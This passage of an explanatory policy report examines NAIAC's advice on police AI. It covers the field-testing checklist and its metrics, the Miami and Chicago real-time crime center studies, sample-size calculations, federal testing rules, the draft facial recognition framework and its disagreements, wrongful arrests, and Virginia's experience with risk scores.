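The strongest methods may also be hard to use. The randomized trials that NAIAC lists all concern body cameras or police patrols, so a department that wanted to run one on an AI tool would have had no example on the list to follow.

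### What to measure

The checklist separates "micro" metrics, which concern individual uses or cases, from "macro" metrics, which concern the law enforcement system as a whole. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, gunshot sensors might be right about nearly every shot while police solve no more shootings than before.

To measure accuracy case by case, researchers first have to decide what to count. This could be people for a tool that identifies suspects, bags for a scanner, or hours of work for software that writes reports from body-camera footage. They also need a way to judge the tool's results that does not depend on the tool itself. If police arrest a man because facial recognition matched his face, the arrest is not independent evidence that the match was correct. Later evidence of his identity would be a better check.

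The researchers can then count false positives (such as matches to the wrong person), false negatives (such as missed weapons), and cases where the tool gives no answer. For a tool that produces scores, they can check whether the predicted risks match what happens.

The system-wide metrics include the clearance rate (roughly the share of cases police solve) and the rates of false searches and false arrests. The checklist also covers officers' time, crime rates, use of force, complaints of abuse, public trust and any chilling effect on free speech. The per-case metrics include harms to individuals, such as lost privacy, fear, fines or a suspended driver's license.

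The subcommittee advised departments to collect as many plausible metrics as possible, since each adds little to the cost of a test. This makes a test more likely to uncover unexpected harms, but it also raises the risk of false positives, which the checklist does not address. If a department checks twenty unrelated metrics at the usual 5 percent threshold, a tool with no effect will, on average, appear to affect one of them. A department should name its main metric before the test begins, but the checklist has no space for this.

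Under the checklist, departments also compare results across groups, such as by race, sex, age, income or neighborhood. They can compare error rates, how often police use the tool for different victims, and how often police solve those victims' cases. The members warned that a disparity does not necessarily show discrimination or an unfair outcome, because confounding factors such as age or gang presence may explain it.

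If police solve fewer cases with young victims, and one racial group has more young victims, a racial gap in clearance rates could appear without any racial bias in the tool. But police often decide whom to record as a gang member, so adjusting a test's results for gang presence could hide bias that the test should find. And if a tool leads to more false arrests in one group, the people arrested are wronged whatever the cause. Equal error rates don't prove fairness either, since officers might use an equally accurate tool far more often in some neighborhoods than in others.

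Last, the department states how long the test will run and when it will test again. The timing of a retest depends on the first results, how fast performance is likely to decline or improve, whether other departments are testing the tool, and the cost. A test that is too short can give the wrong answer. Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida*, found no clear immediate drop in vehicle theft after police installed license plate cameras but a more favorable trend later, so a brief trial might have led police to conclude that the cameras didn't work.

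The checklist sets no pass mark. The Subcommittee based it on two stages of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, "map" and "measure", and left out "manage", the stage at which an agency acts on the results. A department could therefore test a tool carefully, publish poor results and adopt it anyway.

### The Miami study

The Subcommittee quoted a 2023 study of the Miami Police Department's Real Time Crime Center to illustrate the system-wide metrics. Staff at such centers search cameras and databases while officers respond to a crime, and pass on what they find. Miami's center had nine full-time staff and eventually about 580 cameras, along with gunshot detection, license plate readers, facial recognition and social media software.

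The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kimberly Przeszlowski studied 648 violent crimes in which the center had helped. They compared these with a random sample from more than 23,000 other violent crimes in the same period, chosen to have the same mix of neighborhoods and crime types, according to Barao and Mastroianni's *Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)* (2024). After adjusting for other differences, they found that assisted cases had 66 percent higher odds of being cleared, but no significant difference in how long clearance took.

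This is encouraging evidence for the center, but the study evaluated the staff and all their tools together, so it can't show how much facial recognition or any other software contributed. It also did not measure false arrests. The researchers counted a case as cleared when police made an arrest, so arresting an innocent person would have counted as a success.

The researchers acknowledged that selection bias is another difficulty. The center helped investigate only 3 percent of violent crimes, and those were not typical. *The Role and Impact of the Use of Information Technologies by Police*, a companion paper from the same project, shows that private video was available in 286 of the assisted cases and only 71 of the others. Cases with good leads may be easier to solve, but detectives may also ask for help with the hardest ones, so the bias could go either way.

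The effect is smaller in the companion paper's raw figures. Police cleared 39 percent of the assisted cases and 33 percent of the others, or about 28 percent better odds. More than half of the 66 percent therefore appears to come from the statistical adjustments. Adjusting was reasonable because the cases were so different, but the headline figure depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted for the right factors.

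A trial could have avoided much of this uncertainty. If the center received more requests than its staff could handle, it could have chosen among suitable cases by lottery and still helped as many victims as it had the capacity to help. The Subcommittee listed the Miami study as a pre/post test, but the researchers compared cases from the same period, so the study is closer to a large matched case study, the weakest of the six methods.

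The evaluators were also not independent of the center. Guerette was helping to build it as well as evaluate it, and Przeszlowski was one of two doctoral students who worked inside the police department, according to FIU News' *Criminal Justice professor works with Miami police to create real-time crime center* (2019). Armando Aguilar, a member of the Subcommittee, was an assistant chief of the same department. The Subcommittee included his job in its list of members but did not mention the connection when it quoted the study. This does not make the result wrong, but it means that the Subcommittee's main example lacked the independence that the Subcommittee found missing from vendors' tests.

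Chicago police opened similar centers in different districts over three years. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (2024) used this staggered opening for a difference-in-differences test, a stronger design than Miami's. Police1, a news site for police officers, reported the results as a 5 percent increase in solving violent crimes and 12 percent for property crimes.

More recently, the Seattle Police Department (2026) announced that its officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when they worked with its center's analysts. The department analyzed 220,000 responses to emergency calls, but a large sample does not correct for selection. If analysts mostly join calls where an arrest is already likely, the same gap would appear even if they contributed nothing.

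### How many cases does a test need?

Police1 describes the Miami result as a "66% higher likelihood" of clearing a case, which confuses odds with probability. The odds are the share of cases that police clear divided by the share they don't. If police cleared 40 percent of cases without a tool, for example, the odds would be 40 to 60, or about 0.667. Raising those odds by 66 percent would give 1.107, which corresponds to a clearance rate of 1.107 ÷ 2.107, or about 52.5 percent. Raising the probability by 66 percent would give a clearance rate of 66.4 percent.

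An increase from 40 to 52.5 percent would still be a big improvement, but a small department would struggle to detect it. Researchers commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent "power"), with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.525 × 0.475] ÷ (0.525 − 0.40)²

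The result is about 245 cases in each group. If police used the tool in 40 cases a year, roughly as often as Miami reported using facial recognition, they would need six years to collect enough. Cases without the tool are plentiful, so a department could use a much larger comparison group, but it would still need about 125 cases with the tool, or three years' worth. Detecting a smaller effect, such as an increase from 40 to 45 percent, would take about 1,530 cases in each group.

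This is the best argument for the Subcommittee's proposal to fund tests at several sites. Ten departments that each used the tool 40 times a year could collect 245 cases in a little over seven months, although they would need more cases if the tool's effect varied between departments. The calculation is also a reason not to rely on a single small test, because a department that finds no significant effect after 40 cases has learned very little about whether the tool works.

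### OMB's testing rules and federal funding

When the Subcommittee finished its work, OMB's 2024 memo, M-24-10, already required federal agencies to test how high-risk AI performed in a real-world context and to evaluate it independently. The Subcommittee wanted to spell out what a good test involves in policing and to make the results public.

Its 2025 replacement, M-25-21, still requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it. The tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, and must identify both risks and benefits, according to the National Law Review. This is less than the Subcommittee asked for, since an agency can simulate outcomes without having any officers use the tool and without measuring how well officers do the same work now.

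The memo goes further than the checklist in attaching consequences to poor performance. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that does not perform at an appropriate level, and to stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risks. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they were following the rules. They must also publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

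Local police could get federal money for this kind of research before the Subcommittee existed. The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance (2019) funded both the operation and the evaluation of Miami's center through its Smart Policing Initiative. The same program paid for the Tallahassee project, in which Stults and colleagues found that trends in vehicle recoveries, vehicle theft and arrests on warrants improved after the regional center opened, while some broader measures of crime changed little. The project's grant number indicates a 2021 award, so it can't be a result of NAIAC's advice.

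These grants show that the federal government can pay for local field tests without creating a new institution. The Subcommittee's proposal would also have coordinated such tests, so that several departments tested the same tool in the same way and could combine their results. The final recommendations would not have required anyone to use the checklist, and it is unclear whether any police department or federal program has used it voluntarily.

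## What did it say about facial recognition and risk scores, and where did members disagree?

The members never finished their advice on facial recognition, the one technology named in their mandate. They produced only a discussion draft, NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (July 2024). The draft lists competing options on the hardest questions because the members could not agree and wanted the full committee to consider the arguments.

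The full committee apparently never chose between them. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) for July 22 includes a discussion of facial recognition, and in August NAIAC invited public comment on the draft through the Federal Register (2024). NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) for September 4 schedules a vote on the field-testing findings but only a discussion of the facial recognition draft. NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024) for October 10 does not list the draft among the documents up for approval, and NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), the January 2025 list of the committee's published work, omits it. No later version or vote has been found. The draft therefore shows what the Subcommittee was considering in mid-2024, not NAIAC's official advice.

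It begins with four findings:

- Facial recognition, used appropriately, can improve criminal investigations and other police work, such as identifying someone who is incapacitated.
- Unconstrained use seriously threatens civil rights and liberties through errors, bias, invasions of privacy and risks to free expression.
- Current law does not adequately direct or limit its use by police.
- If police are going to use it, they should do so under carefully considered guardrails.

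The last finding leaves open whether police should use facial recognition at all. The members acknowledged that some civil rights groups oppose any police use, and cited a 2022 Pew survey in which 46 percent of Americans thought widespread use would be a good idea and 27 percent a bad one. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) soon supported the third finding, reporting that no federal law expressly authorized or limited the federal government's use of the technology. It also found no comprehensive data on how accurate the Justice Department's facial recognition was in real use.

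### Proposals without alternatives

The members offered only one version of many proposals. The main ones are:

- **Accuracy.** Police should use software only if its vendor can show, with results from NIST's tests, that it is highly accurate across demographic groups.
- **Human review.** A trained person must review the results before anyone acts on them.
- **Search logs.** Agencies should record the reason for each search, the case number, and who requested and ran it.
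- **Disclosure to the defense.** If police ran a search in a case that led to a prosecution, they should give the accused complete information about it, including the results, even if the search did not identify the accused.
- **Booking photos.** At least once a year, police should delete photos of people whose charges were dropped or dismissed, or whom a court acquitted.

Agencies should also send all requests to a designated employee who can reject those that break the agency's use policy. They should not substantively alter a probe image, or make one from a sketch or with AI, unless NIST testing has validated the method.

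Disclosure may be the most useful of these proposals, because defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about. The AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, describes misidentifications that police did not disclose to the people they accused.

The rule on booking photos covers people whose charges failed but does not mention people whom police arrested and photographed but never charged. Someone acquitted just after the annual deletion could also stay in the database for almost a year.

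### Who approves the technology, and for which crimes?

The members agreed that police need some form of democratic approval for facial recognition but disagreed about who should give it. The mildest option would have police inform their local government beforehand and ask for feedback. The middle option would require the local government's approval. The strictest would bar the technology unless the state legislature had passed a law authorizing it, which supporters thought would ensure full political attention and representation.

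Notice alone can be a weak safeguard. On October 11, 2024, *Dallas Police Department's Investigative Facial Recognition Technology* (City of Dallas, 2024), a memo to the mayor and council, announced that police intended to start using Clearview AI's software on October 17. Six days leaves council members little time to ask questions, let alone organize opposition. State legislation would be a much stronger check, but it could take years and would apply the same decision to cities with very different views. The draft addresses federal agencies first, but none of the three options fits them because they have no local council or state legislature above them.

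The members also split over whether police should be able to search for a suspect in any offense that allows an arrest, or only in serious crimes. The draft doesn't record either side's reasons. The broader rule would help with minor crimes for which video is the only evidence. The narrower rule would mean fewer searches, so fewer innocent people would come under suspicion over petty thefts. But "serious" may still cover a lot, since the draft's sample definition, borrowed from a law on foreign diplomats, includes every felony as well as drunk driving and reckless driving.

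### How much should a match count?

The most consequential split was over how far a match should count toward probable cause. The members considered three rules:

- **No weight.** Police may treat a match as a lead, but must establish probable cause entirely from other evidence.
- **The weight of an anonymous tip.** A match can't establish probable cause alone, but it can contribute alongside other evidence.
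- **Weight that depends on testing.** A match counts for nothing unless independent field tests have shown consistent performance in similar conditions.

If police had no other way to get more evidence, supporters of the testing rule wanted the weight given to a match to reflect both the tool's record in the field and its confidence score for that match. The members also said the no-weight rule would not allow police to hide a search from a judge.

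An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. Suppose police run 100 searches and the software always returns a top match. The culprit is in the enrollment database in 50 searches, and the software ranks him first in 40 of those, or 80 percent. In the other 60 searches, the top match is an innocent person. The top match is right only 40 percent of the time, though a test limited to people in the database would give 80 percent. Software that returns no match when the faces are too dissimilar would produce fewer wrong names but also miss some culprits.

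Now suppose a witness saw the culprit leave in his own car, a model that one person in ten owns. All 40 of the correctly matched people own one, as do about six of the 60 innocent ones. If the top match owns that model, the chance that he is the culprit rises to 40 in 46, or 87 percent.

Under the no-weight rule, police could not arrest him on this evidence, because the only evidence that counts is a car that a tenth of the population owns. Under the tip rule, the car and the match together might be enough. Under the testing rule, the match would count only if the software had been independently tested in the field. But the rule requires "consistent" performance, and software that was consistently right 40 percent of the time might qualify. The testing rule also does not rule out an arrest based on a match alone, whereas the tip rule does.

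In theory, the tip rule leads to better decisions than the no-weight rule because it doesn't discard relevant evidence, but only if officers know that a match is right 40 percent of the time and don't treat it as near certain. Few departments could know this without the kind of field test that the Subcommittee recommended elsewhere. Until they do, the no-weight rule is safer, though it will sometimes delay the arrest of a guilty person. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, is closer to the tip rule because it says a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause. It also limits searches to investigations of listed crimes, most of them serious.

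### Why a line-up adds little

Police often show a witness a line-up that includes the person the facial recognition software found. The software selected him because he looks like the culprit, and a witness who remembers the culprit's face may pick him for the same reason, so the witness's choice isn't independent confirmation.

To continue the example, suppose witnesses pick the culprit 70 percent of the time and an innocent lookalike 50 percent of the time. They would pick 28 of the 40 culprits and 30 of the 60 innocent people. The chance that a person they pick is guilty would be 28 in 58, or 48 percent, only slightly higher than the 40 percent before the line-up. If the innocent suspects had no special resemblance to the culprit and witnesses picked only 10 percent of them, the chance would be 82 percent.

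This creates a loophole in all three rules on weight. Even the no-weight rule allows police to rely on testimony, and a witness's choice from a line-up is testimony. The members had begun to discuss two ways to close it. One would forbid police from putting a matched suspect in a line-up unless they also had independent, reliable evidence against that person. The other would allow the line-up but require evidence independent of both the match and the witness's choice before police could claim probable cause. The first is better because it also avoids fixing the wrong face in a witness's memory.

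Under Orlando police policy, a facial recognition match is only a lead and not probable cause. But according to Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong*, officers put a man named Burgess in a photo line-up after a search that relied on a decades-old mug shot, and a hotel employee picked him. The state attorney eventually dropped the case.

Detroit has adopted the stricter approach. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and agreed not to hold line-ups based on a match alone. Police facial recognition searches had already fallen from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports a further 91 percent drop since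 2023, which implies about nine searches a year. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to accuse the wrong person, but the figures don't measure whether the remaining searches are more accurate or how many useful leads police have lost.

### Private databases or mug shots?

A slight majority of the members preferred enrollment databases that private companies collect and manage, which include a wider range of people. Several strongly objected to mug shot databases, which they considered biased and self-fulfilling. A search of mug shots can return only people police have arrested before, so wrong matches fall on the same people and neighborhoods, and any new arrests add more photos to the database.

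The other options were to ban private databases, including those built from images scraped from the internet, or to allow them only if the companies met special data security standards. The draft gives no reason for a ban, but one obvious reason is that people who post family photos have not agreed to let police search those photos for suspects indefinitely.

In the earlier example, if a larger private database contained the culprit 90 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and the software still ranked him first in 80 percent of the searches where he was present, the top match would be right 72 percent of the time. But a larger database also contains more lookalikes. If lookalikes reduced that 80 percent to 60, the top match would be right only 54 percent of the time.

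Police can also search databases of driver's license photos, which a public agency holds and which cover most adults, whether or not they have been arrested. The members would have allowed this if the agency that supplied the photos gave the public explicit notice.

### Surveillance and real-time searches

The members left surveillance for later. They defined it as using facial recognition on large groups of people, across many places, or to track someone over time. Scanning a crowd for people with arrest warrants is one example. This is a major omission because these uses most threaten anonymity in public, and the members acknowledged in the draft that surveillance increases concern about abuse.

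Members disagreed even about using facial recognition at scale to find abducted children and trafficking victims. Some wanted to promote this use as a leading example of the technology's benefits. Others feared that it would set a precedent for mass surveillance and encourage cities to install more cameras.

The draft covers real-time searches for a single suspect, such as those during an urgent investigation. At least one member worried that time pressure would make officers more likely to misjudge a match or escalate an encounter. The majority, relying partly on briefings from the Miami and New York City police, concluded that the benefit of quick leads outweighed the added risk.

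Those departments know how the tool works in practice, but they also have an interest in keeping it. In New York, a police spokesman denied that the department had made false arrests based on matches, but the public defenders' group Legal Aid described a man whom police held for a month in 2022 before his case was dismissed, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* (August 2025).

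### What the wrongful arrests suggest

Nobody has a complete count of wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine in the United States as of March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, published in June 2026, calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested this way. The true number is probably higher, since some defendants never learn that police ran a search. Nobody can calculate a national error rate without also knowing how many searches police run.

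The harm in individual cases can be severe. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, according to the Federation. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes a woman who lost her job because of her arrest.

In nine of the ten cases public by August 2025, the victim was Black, according to Biometric Update. NIST has found bias in most of the algorithms it tested, but the top-ranked ones show very small differences between groups in its latest benchmarks. The draft's accuracy requirement would therefore help by steering police toward better software.

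Better software alone would not have protected everyone, however. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Representative Lucy McBath said at a July hearing that they had not been looking for a visibly pregnant woman (House Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation*, 2025). Police held Woodruff for 11 hours, and the charges were dismissed a month later. Her pregnancy was evidence that they had the wrong person, and a rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest would have addressed this failure more directly than more accurate software.

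A week after that hearing, Representative Ted Lieu introduced *H.R. 4695* (2025), a bill to regulate police use of facial recognition. Like the draft, it covers search logs and accuracy testing, and it adds sections on audits and enforcement. It does not appear to have become law.

### The missing advice on risk scores

The Subcommittee made much less progress on risk assessment tools. In February 2024, its working group on "predictive policing" was preparing guidance on risk scores, event detection, investigations of known suspects and private companies' reports to police. The roadmap's examples of scoring included bail decisions, the Border Patrol's choice of which vehicles to search, and models meant to distinguish terrorists from nonviolent radicals.

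By April, NAIAC's minutes no longer listed the group as active. In January 2025, the committee's web page listed working groups on identification and surveillance, accountability and officer training, but none on prediction (NAIAC, 2025). NIST's archive contains no recommendation devoted to risk scores. The Subcommittee's general advice on use policies, usage reports and field tests would apply to high-risk scoring tools, but it does not cover questions specific to them, such as whether a judge should detain someone because of a prediction.

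The Subcommittee used research on recidivism scores, which estimate the chance that a person will commit another crime, to illustrate its field-test checklist. One important study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), examined what happened when Virginia's judges began to receive such scores in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges were free to ignore the scores.

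The researchers first compared defendants whose risk scores were just above or just below the cutoffs that changed the recommended sentence. Their scores were almost the same, so a sharp difference in their sentences was probably due to the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

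The researchers then used a difference-in-differences test to compare defendants eligible for scoring with ineligible ones, before and after the change. Among nonviolent offenders, overall incarceration and sentence length stayed the same. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also reports no detectable gains in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

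One reason was that the tool gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges often consider youth a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

The researchers found no evidence that the scores increased racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that appeared to respond most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges used their discretion more leniently for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same high score.

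For sex offenders, the tool could only recommend longer sentences, yet average sentences fell, which was the opposite of what the state had intended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have made judges more willing to be lenient, since they could defend themselves by pointing to the score if the person later committed another crime.

These findings come from one state and an old tool, and they concern sentencing rather than policing. They are still a strong reason to test how people use a score as well as how well it predicts. An earlier simulation suggested that using an algorithm to decide pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population, but it assumed the algorithm would make the decisions. In Virginia, judges made the sentencing decisions, and the expected benefits did not appear.
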